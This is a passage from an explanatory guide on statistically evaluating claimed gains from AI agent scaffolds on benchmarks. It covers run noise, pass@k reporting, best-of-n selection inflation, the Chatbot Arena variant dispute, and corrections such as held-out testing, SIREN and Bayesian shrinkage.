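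Adjacent entries on a leaderboard are also the hardest to tell apart statistically. The reanalysis found significant differences in 77% of all 325 pairs of entries, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. Differences between scaffolds were sometimes large too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22 points higher in one scaffold than in another, although Gemini 3 Pro varied by only 4 points across four scaffolds.

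### Rules for combining runs

How a team combines several runs into one score can change the size of the gain or even reverse it. Suppose the baseline in the invented claim solves the same 80 tasks in every run. The scaffold solves 52 of those every time. It succeeds half the time on the other 28 and on 52 tasks that the baseline never solves. This fits the earlier assumptions: the scaffold solves 92 tasks on average, the systems differ on about 40 tasks in a typical run, and the variance splits almost evenly.

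| How the team combines five runs | Baseline | Scaffold | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score (pass@1) | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Tasks solved in most runs | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Score of the highest run | 40% | about 49% | about +9 points |
| Tasks solved at least once (pass@5) | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| Tasks solved every time | 40% | 27% | −13 points |

The average estimates what a user gets from a single attempt, so it is the best default. Pass@5 is useful if the user can recognise a correct result, for example by running reliable software tests. Otherwise, the user may not know which of the five attempts to keep. Counting only tasks solved every time suits work in which even an occasional failure is serious.

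The majority rule leaves the gain unchanged here only because the uncertain tasks each have a 50% chance of success. It would count tasks with a 60% chance as solved about 68% of the time, and tasks with a 40% chance about 32% of the time. Reporting the highest-scoring run raises the score only through luck.

A paper must count repeated runs the same way for both systems it compares. In the KTH study, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1). It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% all five times. Comparing its pass@5 with its pass@1 would show a "gain" of 18.5 points without any change to the agent. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early paper on scaffolds for software repair, reports a similar gap between its average of 17.9% over six runs and its pass@6 of 32.7%, although each run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%.

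Pass@5 cannot be calculated from the average score alone. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 1 − (1 − 0.344)⁵, or 88%, at least once in five attempts. The measured figure is much lower because the agent has almost no chance on many tasks and a high chance on others. The usual method therefore works task by task. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

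1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task solved in 3 of 10 runs, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Averaging over all tasks gives the benchmark's pass@5. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive exact formulas for the run noise in this estimate, but a claim about new tasks also needs to allow for the choice of tasks.

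### When to add runs and when to add tasks

Extra runs help most when a team has made only one or two and run noise is large. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, run noise makes up three quarters of the variance, and going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Teams can also remove noise at its source. Terminal-Bench adjusted the time, processing power and memory for each task in version 4.0, which reduced timeouts and errors.

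For a fixed number of attempts, new tasks reduce the standard error more than repeated ones. If half the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from randomness between runs, one run on 400 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, the same as an unlimited number of runs on 200 tasks. One attempt at each of 1,000 different tasks would give 1.4 points, the figure you get by wrongly counting five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 independent attempts.

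New tasks cost money to write and check, however, so it can still make sense to repeat existing ones. The best number of runs, according to a formula that Zhou and colleagues use, is

√((run variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run on one task)).

For the invented claim, five runs per task would be the best choice if a new task cost 25 times as much as running both systems on it once. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes saving more by ending the repeats early on tasks where the model behaves consistently.

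Once run noise is small, only more tasks can make a claim about new tasks more precise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs of each agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, but they include only run noise, so the result applies only to the 500 tasks they used. If the systems differ on 20% of tasks and the variance splits evenly between run noise and differences between tasks, no number of runs on 500 tasks would reliably detect a gain of less than about 4 points on new ones. The limit could be much lower for two very similar systems, as in Wang's example.

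Adding more tasks also improves reliability only up to a point. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.935 overall, though adjacent entries may still be too close to tell apart. Rankings of models regardless of scaffold scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most 0.097. To rank models more reliably, testers would have to run them in more scaffolds.

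## Find out how many results the reported one was chosen from

The team in the invented claim scored eight variants of its scaffold on the same 200 tasks and published the best one. The standard errors calculated so far would be appropriate if the team had chosen that variant in advance. Picking the highest of several scores adds another error, which on average can only raise the reported gain. The size of this error depends on how many variants were tested, how noisy their scores were and how similar the variants were to each other.

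### Three meanings of "best of n"

Researchers use "best of n" for three different procedures, and only one of them inflates a gain by itself.

Some systems make several attempts at a task and choose one to submit without knowing the right answer. Wang and colleagues tried a five-attempt version of this method on Terminal-Bench. The system might choose by taking the most common answer, running whatever software tests the user has, or having a model compare the attempts. The score is legitimate because the extra attempts are part of the method.

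Pass@k relies on the benchmark's own grader to find a successful attempt, so it misleads when a paper sets it beside a baseline's pass@1.

Best-of-n selection means scoring n candidates on the benchmark and reporting the highest score. The candidates may be prompts, scaffolds, settings or repeated runs of one system. This inflates the reported gain, because any luck that helped the top candidate on these tasks won't carry over to new ones.

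Developers often publish more than one kind of score. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* shows that the company's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 76.1% of the 500 tasks in a single attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. The 5.1-point difference comes from the two extra attempts. A rival that solved 78% in one attempt would have the better single-attempt score, because the score to compare it with is 76.1%.

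Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page that compares several agents, also lists 82% and 88% for its agent with the model's thinking mode on, from a random sample of 100 tasks. A reader could therefore find four figures between 76% and 88% for the same company's agent running the same model. To compare one of them with a rival's score, the reader needs to know the number of attempts, the number of tasks and the settings. Snorkel AI's (2026) Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard makes this easier by showing the share of tasks each model solved on a single trial, on at least one of three trials and on all three.

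A score reported from five attempts may be their average rather than the best of them. According to *Section 6*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, the model's 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is an average over five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Another page of the notes, *SWE-bench*, reports that the model averaged 59.0% on SWE-bench Multimodal, where the tasks include screenshots. The five trials ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, so reporting only the best one would have added 2.4 points.

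### How much luck adds to the highest score

Suppose several candidates are equally good, and chance scatters their measured gains around the same true value. The highest measured gain will usually be above that value. With five candidates, the expected excess is 1.16 standard errors. It grows slowly as candidates are added, and with 100 it is still less than twice what it is with eight.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but candidates tested on the same tasks share some of their luck. An unusually easy set of tasks may raise all their scores, and an unlucky baseline run makes all their gains look larger. Shared luck can't help one candidate beat another. Only the luck particular to each candidate can do that, and it shrinks as the correlation between the gains rises:

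expected inflation = expected maximum × standard error × √(1 − correlation).

With five runs, the gain in the invented claim has a standard error of 2.4 points. If its eight variants are equally good and their gains have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best adds 1.42 × 2.4 × √0.5, or about 2.4 points, to the reported gain on average. The table shows the result for other numbers of variants.

| Equally good variants | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Added to the gain if the correlation is 0.5 | Added to the gain if the correlation is 0.8 |
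| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.3 points | 2.7 points |

A correlation of 0.5 between gains is a reasonable starting point because the gains share a baseline. Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that subtracting the same score from several independent scores is enough to produce this correlation. By their formula, the correlation is also 0.5 when the variants resemble each other as much as they resemble the baseline. Variants of one scaffold probably resemble each other more than they resemble the baseline, which would raise the correlation and reduce the inflation.

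Yang and Chen also found that, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores of models from the same family typically had a correlation of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for models from different companies. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the gains of related models over an outside rival. If the gains of the invented variants were equally correlated, choosing among eight would add about 1.9 points. This is only a rough guide, because the families consisted of differently trained models, not different scaffolds around one model.

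The formula also assumes the variants are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it will usually score highest without luck, and the inflation will be smaller.

Selection also weakens the evidence that the scaffold works at all. If none of the eight variants had an effect, the best one would still show an average gain of 2.4 points. It would reach 6 points about 4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a single variant chosen in advance. That 4% exceeds the 2.5% chance of a false positive in the scaffold's favour that the usual 5% test allows, so the gain is no longer significant. The best of eight would need a gain of about 6.4 points to pass the test, whereas a single variant would need 4.8.

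On small benchmarks, the inflation can be larger than many published gains. Xu and colleagues estimated it at 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top entry on each of 14 benchmarks. For the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, the estimates were 3.1 and 3.9 points, even though one of them compared just seven models.

### The EmotionPrompt headline

An early claim about prompting shows how far the best result can be from the average. In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed EmotionPrompt, which adds an emotional sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to a task. They tried 11 such sentences on six models and reported a relative improvement of 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests.

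Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the improvement from the original paper's results before running new tests. They found that the paper had focused on the best-performing of 11 sentences. When they averaged all 11, the relative improvement was 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks.

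The average shows what to expect from picking one of the sentences at random. If some sentences work better than others, someone who found the best one for a task might do better than that. But the 115% doesn't show how much better, because the same results were used to choose the best sentence and to measure its effect. Measuring the effect separately would require testing the chosen sentence on new questions.

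Relative percentages can also make a gain look larger than it is. A rise from 4% to 8% is a 100% relative improvement, but the model solves only four more tasks in every hundred. Snorkel AI describes Claude Opus 5's score of 62.1% on its leaderboard as a 40% improvement over the previous model, which is a gain of about 18 percentage points.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about hidden selection concerns models, but the same statistics apply to scaffolds. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into an Arena Score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

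*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. It counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box still gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

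Arena, which runs the site, replied that the effect was far smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrank towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

The two sides were largely measuring different things. Singh and colleagues gave their simulated variants different levels of true skill, so the best score rose partly because the company had found a better model. The operators simulated identical variants, so any increase was luck. They argue in their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that real differences between variants are not a problem, since a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model.

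The two sides' numbers are much closer when they make the same assumption. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, an appendix by Singh and colleagues gives an increase of 17.7 points. It uses the approximation √(2 ln n), which is too high when n is 50. The exact expected maximum is 2.25 standard errors of 6.3 points each, so the increase should be about 14 points, which is not far from the operators' 11.

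The appendix also has an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With the exact maximum, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average variant, of which about 43 would reflect a better model and 4 would be luck. If inflation means the part of a score that would disappear with fresh votes, the operators are right that it is small here.

That calculation doesn't answer a further objection from Singh and colleagues. They showed that a company with a weaker group of models can overtake one with a stronger group if it tests many variants and its rival submits only one. Also, the variant that wins the most votes on the site may not be the best for other uses.

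Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. Each margin was about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is not unusual, and the experiment doesn't show that the scores were faulty. But a company that could publish the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average without improving its model.

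The operators' point about new votes doesn't apply to most scaffold claims. Arena promised to label a published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if more than 10 variants had been in testing at once. If the 3,000 votes that guided the choice still count equally, those 2,000 would remove about 40% of the inflation due to luck, and further votes would remove more. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks gets no such new data, so a variant that won by luck keeps its inflated score.

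### How often the winner is truly the best

When the leading models have close scores, a little luck can decide which comes first. *The Leaderboard Lottery* tested this with data modelled on six tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the test prompts were redrawn, the top-scoring model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. A method for listing every model that could plausibly be the best, with 95% confidence, returned 8 to 35 models.

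Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, where two entries shared first place. In repeated samples of the benchmark's tasks, each of the two came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry did about 26% of the time.

Rankings from human votes can be fragile too. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a case in which removing two votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The two votes were not picked at random, so the example shows how much a few unusual votes can matter but doesn't show how likely the ranking is to be wrong.

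A winner that is probably not the best can still be a good choice. If the top ten systems are nearly equal, a user loses little by picking any of them. In the invented claim, the eight variants are equal, so a user would benefit as much from any other variant as from the winner.

The danger is greater when a paper explains why one variant did best. Suppose the highest-scoring of the eight variants had a long-term memory, and the paper concludes that the scaffold works because of memory. If the variants are equally good, the one with memory came first by chance and its score doesn't support that conclusion, even if the scaffold as a whole helps.

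### Selective reporting of benchmarks, models and stopping points

A team that tests only one scaffold can still choose which result to report. If it tries the scaffold on five benchmarks with four models each, it has 20 gains to choose from. If the scaffold has no effect and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will be significantly positive. The largest would average 1.87 standard errors, which is about 4.5 points at the precision of the invented claim. Results from the same scaffold are usually correlated, so the true figures would be lower. Readers who see only one benchmark and one model can't tell that the team had other results to choose from.

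The same applies to the choice of tasks within a benchmark, the grading rules, the number of steps an agent may take and the software used to run the test. Each choice may have a good reason, but it becomes selection if the team makes it after seeing which option gives the larger gain. Reporting results under more than one setting reduces the problem. For example, the notes on Claude Mythos Preview give its 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the 92.1% it reached with corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit.

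Choosing when to stop a test can also inflate the reported gain. A team might add tasks in batches, check the gain after each batch and stop as soon as it is significant at the 5% level. With five equally spaced checks, a scaffold with no effect would reach significance about 14% of the time. A team that keeps revising a scaffold until it beats the baseline, then writes the paper, is using a similar rule.

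The number of baseline versions matters too, since inflation cancels only if the team searched about as hard for a good baseline.

Published papers rarely contain enough information to rule any of this out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores about ten points apart for what appeared to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then scored twelve papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described its evaluation. The eight that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four that introduced older kinds of test averaged 0.66.

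Only two of the eight agent papers received full marks for describing how they ran the model, a category that includes the number of attempts and how the score combined them. As Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, the missing cost figures also prevent a reader from telling a single attempt from a search through a thousand.

A single auditor did all the scoring. The audit covered papers that introduce benchmarks, so it can't show how often selection goes undisclosed in papers about scaffolds. It found omissions but no false statements, so missing details are a reason to ask questions rather than evidence of dishonesty.

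### Signs of hidden selection

The clearest sign is often the paper's table of ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed or changed. If these versions ran on the same tasks as the final system, the reported result was chosen from at least as many results as the table lists. The published code may contain settings for more versions. If a paper mentions no separate tasks for development, the final version was probably chosen using the test tasks.

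Other signs are weaker. The team may have used an unusual setting without explaining it, such as a limit of 37 steps, or changed the settings between benchmarks. It may have left out a benchmark or model that earlier papers on the subject included, or reported results on 150 of a benchmark's 500 tasks without saying how it picked them. Small samples are often due to cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model. A random sample chosen in advance makes the result noisier but doesn't inflate it.

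A reader who can contact the team should ask:

- How many variants, prompts and settings did you score on these tasks, including those you dropped early?
- Which tasks did you use to choose the final version, and do any of them count towards the reported score?
- What did the other variants score?
- How many versions of the baseline did you try?
- Did you choose the benchmarks, the models and the number of tasks before you saw any results?
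- How many attempts did each system make at each task, and how did you combine them?
- How much did you spend on all the experiments, including those that are not in the paper?

Which tasks the team used to choose the variant matters most. If it had compared its eight variants on other tasks and run only the winner on these 200, the choice would not have inflated the gain, however many variants it had tried. When a team uses the same tasks for both, readers can estimate the inflation from the losing variants' scores, as described in the next section.

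Counting the variants is harder when a team improves a scaffold step by step. Each new version builds on one that scored well, so it can inherit changes that happened to suit the test tasks. The table of expected maximums doesn't cover this kind of search, because its values apply only to candidates fixed in advance.

When nobody will disclose the number of candidates, a reader can calculate how many would undermine the claim, as Yang and Chen propose for leaderboards. With a correlation of 0.5, the invented gain would stay significant if the team had chosen it from up to four variants. Yang and Chen applied the calculation to the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In their simplest version, its lead over a rival would stay significant if the model had been chosen from as many as 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar the variants were. A stricter version,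 which allowed for more of the uncertainty, lowered the limit to eight, assuming a correlation of at least 0.56 between the variants' scores.

In 391 of the 394 compared pairs of neighbouring models from different companies, the lead was too small to be significant even if there had been no hidden variants.

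## Correct the score of a selected winner

If the eight variants in the invented claim are equally good, about 2.4 of the 6 points come from picking the highest score. Here are four ways to correct for this, in order of preference. Which ones a reader can use depends mostly on how much data the team has released.

| Correction | What it needs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the winner once on fresh tasks | New tasks of the same kind, and the money to run both systems | A small test is noisy, and reusing the tasks brings the bias back |
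| Repeatedly split the tasks into a part that selects and a part that scores | Every variant's result on every task | The team built the variants using all the tasks |
| Shrink the gain towards a typical value | The gain, its standard error and an estimate of how much true gains vary | That estimate is wrong |
| Calculate an interval that allows for selection | Every variant's gain, and how closely their errors are correlated | Close scores make the interval very wide |

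*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose the winning variant has a measured gain of 6 points and a true gain of 3, while the best variant has a true gain of 4. The measured gain is 3 points above the winner's true gain, but only 2 points above the best variant's. The 1-point difference is regret, the gain users lose because the team chose the wrong variant. To keep regret low, a team should use all its data and choose the variant with the highest score. It needs to correct that score to predict how well the variant will do, not to choose a different one.

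### Test the winner on fresh tasks

In a fresh test, the team freezes the winning variant and the baseline, runs both on tasks that were not used to build or choose either, and reports the result whatever it is. The gain measured this way is right on average, no matter how many variants the team tried.

With 200 fresh tasks and five runs of each system, the standard error would again be 2.4 points. If the true gain were 3.7 points, the measured gain would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the scaffold does nothing.

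The team also has to keep the old and new results apart, because averaging the gain on the 200 old tasks with the gain on 200 new ones would bring back half the inflation. If the team adjusts the scaffold after a low score and retests it on the new tasks, those tasks become part of the search. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that repeated use of the same held-back data can invalidate the usual statistical guarantees.

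### Split the tasks repeatedly

If the team publishes every variant's result on every task, anyone can use the existing tasks to simulate a fresh test. They draw 100 of the 200 tasks at random, find the variant with the highest gain on them, and measure that variant's gain on the other 100.

A single split scores the winner on only 100 of the 200 tasks, which raises the standard error from 2.4 points to 3.4. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was the best way to remove the bias when the treatments were equally good or differed slightly. When one was much better, the uncorrected score worked best, because luck had little effect on which one won.

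Repeating the split makes the result depend less on how the tasks happened to be divided. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, using five splits instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%. All the splits reuse the same tasks, so treating ten splits as ten independent tests would make the margin of error too small.

Splitting also tends to make the estimate a little low if the variants really differ, because a choice based on 100 tasks is less reliable than one based on 200. If different splits lead to different choices, the average describes the team's selection method rather than the variant it published.

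The method fails if the team designed its variants by studying failures on all 200 tasks, because both halves then influenced the designs. Nested cross-validation solves this by repeating the whole search with one group of tasks left out, testing the result on that group, and doing the same for each group in turn. Zhang and colleagues did this for one model on law questions, which took 20 complete searches. That is practical for an automatic search, but a team that improved its scaffold by hand can't repeat its search without being influenced by what it already learned from the left-out tasks.

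### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed repeated splitting into a procedure called SIREN, for reporting the results of automatic prompt searches. It has four steps:

1. **Freeze the shortlist.** The search runs on its own questions and ends with a short list of candidate prompts. Nobody adds or changes a candidate after that.
2. **Split repeatedly.** The testers take a separate set of questions and divide it at random into two halves. They do this ten times.
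3. **Select softly.** In each split, the scores on one half give every candidate a weight, with more weight for higher scores. The testers then take the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. The mean over the ten splits is the estimate.
4. **Bootstrap by item.** A question can affect the estimate by changing the weights or by changing the scores they apply to. SIREN adds up both effects for each question, multiplies each total by a random number, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

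Soft selection is used to make the interval reliable. If two candidates are nearly tied, a few questions can change which one ranks first, and the bootstrap misses this variation. In simulations where each split picked a single winner, 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft selection, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven open-weight models, four search budgets and two search methods. One method tried prompts at random, and the other used DSPy, a prompt-optimisation library. For each of the 176 combinations, they compared the highest score on the shortlist with a reference value. They also checked whether each way of reporting gave the right sign, meaning that it matched the reference on whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

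| Questions and search method | Highest score minus the reference, on average | Right sign using the highest score | Right sign using SIREN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

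These results make the highest score look much worse than it is, because the reference follows SIREN's own soft selection rule. With the weights used in the experiment, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the average quality of the shortlist. Most people would use the best prompt, which can be better than the default even if the average prompt is worse.

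An appendix to the paper compares each way of reporting with its own target, which for the highest score is the expected quality of the prompt that choosing the top scorer would select. Measured this way, its average overstatement across all 176 combinations falls from 1.85 points to 0.22, and the highest score has the right sign in 165 cases, as many as SIREN.

The figure of 0.22 is probably too low, however. The appendix treats each prompt's score on the observed questions as its true quality, so a prompt that was lucky on those questions counts as a good one. In another of the paper's simulations, all the prompts were identical, yet the highest of ten scores on 500 questions was 3.1 points too high on average. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would add about 2 points with the 1,251 mathematics questions. The random searches on mathematics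 also kept ten prompts, so their true bias was probably between 0.2 and 2 points. At least a third of the 3.1-point gap reflects real differences between prompts.

A team that plans to use only the winner can make SIREN's weights favour the top candidate much more strongly. The estimate then better reflects what the team will use, but the interval becomes less reliable when the top candidates are nearly tied.

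### Shrink the gain

If a paper gives only the winner's gain, a reader can still correct it by shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a typical value. Shrinkage requires a prior, which describes how large the reader would expect true gains to be before seeing the result. Suppose that true gains from new scaffolds follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the error in a measured gain also follows a bell curve, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

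By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true gain g, given a measured gain y, is proportional to

exp(−g² / (2 × prior variance)) × exp(−(y − g)² / (2 × standard error²)).

This is also a bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where g / prior variance = (y − g) / standard error². Solving for g gives

corrected gain = y × prior variance / (prior variance + standard error²).

For the invented claim, the multiplier is 9 / (9 + 5.76), or 0.61, which reduces the claimed gain from 6 points to about 3.7. If the prior is right, the true gain has a 95% chance of lying between about 0 and 7 points.

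The multiplier is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences between scaffolds. A noisier test has a lower multiplier. With only one run of each system, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the corrected gain would be 2.9 points. If the typical gain isn't zero, the multiplier applies to the difference between the measured gain and the typical gain.

### Shrink or subtract, but not both

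Subtracting the 2.4 points expected from selection leaves 3.6, close to the 3.7 from shrinkage. This is a coincidence, because only subtraction depends on how many variants the team tested. If the team had tested 100 equally good variants, subtraction would leave 1.7 points, and if it had tested only one, subtraction would leave all 6. Shrinkage would give 3.7 in either case. It reduces the gain even when only one variant was tested, because a gain well above the typical one is probably partly due to luck.

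Applying both corrections would count the same luck twice and reduce the gain to 2.2 points. Suppose eight variants have true gains drawn independently from the prior, and independent errors. On average, the highest measured gain would be 5.5 points, and that variant's true gain would be 3.3. Multiplying 5.5 by 0.61 already gives 3.3, so subtracting more would make the estimate too low.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives a general proof that a Bayesian estimate needs no further correction for selection when the prior describes the candidates properly. A correction is still needed when the analysis includes only experiments that passed some test, such as a company's criteria for launching a product. A prior based on published gains has this problem, because many of those gains were also selected as winners.

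The argument against applying both corrections also depends on each variant's true gain being a separate draw from the prior, but variants of one scaffold are usually more alike than separate draws would be. If all eight are equally good, their scores are eight measurements of one true gain, and the number to shrink is their average, which would be about 3.6 points. The average has a standard error of 1.8 points, lower than that of a single score, so the multiplier rises to 0.74 and the corrected gain is 2.6. The estimate of 3.7 is reasonable if the variants differed a lot, but 2.6 is better if they barely differed.

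Subtraction depends even more on how alike the candidates are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint from August, measured this similarity by scoring pools of 105 to 111 prompts on three text-classification tasks. By two estimates, each pool behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model were the least diverse, which surprised the researchers. They also compared six ways of reporting the best prompt's score. Subtracting the luck expected for the effective number of independent candidates matched or beat every other method on mean squared error, while using the full number of prompts subtracted far too much.

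These results come from two small models doing simple classification, so the effective numbers may be quite different for scaffolds. They are also hard to reconcile with the preprint's largest measured bias, 8.8 points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 items. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so by the usual formula a bias of 8.8 points would require at least 16 independent candidates.

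### Where the prior could come from

The corrected gain depends heavily on the prior. The table shows what happens to the 6-point gain under different assumptions.

| Standard deviation of true gains | Corrected gain if the typical gain is 0 | Corrected gain if the typical gain is 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 2 points | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 3 points | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |
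| 5 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 points | 5.7 points | 5.8 points |

The best source for a prior would be independent reruns of many scaffolds, since nobody would have picked those results for being high. If only published gains are available, their spread will be wider than that of the true gains because it includes noise. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the published gains corrects for noise but not for selection.

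The losing variants' results can also help correct the winner's score. Berman and colleagues describe a method, empirical Bayes, that shrinks each result towards the average of all the candidates. Suppose the eight measured gains average 3 points and have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7. Real differences then account for a variance of 4 − 2.9, or 1.1, which is 28% of the total. The winner is 3 points above the average, so its corrected gain is 3 + 0.28 × 3, or about 3.8 points. This doesn't correct for luck that all eight variants share, such as a bad run of the baseline. It is also imprecise, because eight results are too few to measure the spread well.

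With a large collection of comparable results, a reader can avoid assuming a bell curve for the true gains. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) describes a method by the statistician Bradley Efron that needs only the distribution of the measured gains:

corrected gain = measured gain + standard error² × slope of the log density at that gain.

Large gains are usually rarer than moderate ones, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. If the measured gains follow a bell curve, the formula gives the same result as before.

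The shape of the prior matters most for very large gains. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3 points, the simple formula shrinks a measured gain of 30 points to about 18. Chance would then have to account for the other 12 points, or five standard errors, which almost never happens. It is more sensible to conclude that a few scaffolds have much larger effects than the prior allows. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) found that corrections based on a bell curve reduced the winner's curse in estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods but didn't eliminate it.

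### Intervals that allow for selection

Andrews and colleagues also developed corrections that need no prior. The simplest case has two candidates with independent errors. Because the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up, its possible scores follow a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the winner's observed score the median of this truncated curve. Using other percentiles in place of the median gives the ends of a confidence interval.

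The correction is larger when the runner-up's measured gain is closer to the winner's. Suppose the errors in the invented claim have a correlation of 0.5. If the runner-up had a gain of 3 points, the corrected estimate would stay at about 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11, similar to the usual interval. If the runner-up had a gain of 5 points, the estimate would fall to 4.9 and the interval would run from about −5 to 11. If the runner-up had a gain of 5.9 points, the estimate would be about −14 points, which is implausible.

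Another approach, projection, makes the interval wide enough to cover the true gains of all eight variants at once. Here the interval would run from about −0.4 to 12.4 points, however close the top scores were. Projection avoids absurd results near a tie, but its interval is too wide when one variant is clearly the best. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, which uses the truncated curve but keeps the interval within limits set by projection. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid more stable than the methods based on resampling, but its intervals were still wider than necessary.

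When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed a charity experiment, the corrected estimate for the best fundraising offer fell below the conventional confidence interval, so a reader who saw only that interval would have ruled out the better estimate.

*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to whole league tables, where the lowest scores tend to be too low for the same reason that the highest tend to be too high. Both errors inflate the gap between the best and worst versions of a scaffold.

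### When a paper gives only one number

Many papers report little more than a rise in score, such as from 40% to 46%. A reader can still look up the number of tasks in the benchmark and use it with the score to estimate the standard error. For 200 tasks and a single run, the rule of thumb from Wang's measurements gives 3.5 points. With the same prior as before, the 6-point gain shrinks to 2.6 points. It would shrink to 1.5 points if the standard deviation of true gains were 2 points, and to 4.1 if it were 5. Reporting this range is better than reporting a single corrected figure.

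The gain shrinks more here than with five runs, because the reader can't assume that the team made unreported extra runs. If the paper also leaves out the baseline's score, the reader can't calculate a gain to correct.

Shrinkage can also change which of two scaffolds looks better. Under the same assumptions, a 6-point gain on 200 tasks shrinks to 2.6 points, but a 5-point gain on 500 tasks shrinks only to 3.3. The scaffold with the smaller reported gain therefore probably has the larger true gain.

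## Compare against a baseline given the same compute

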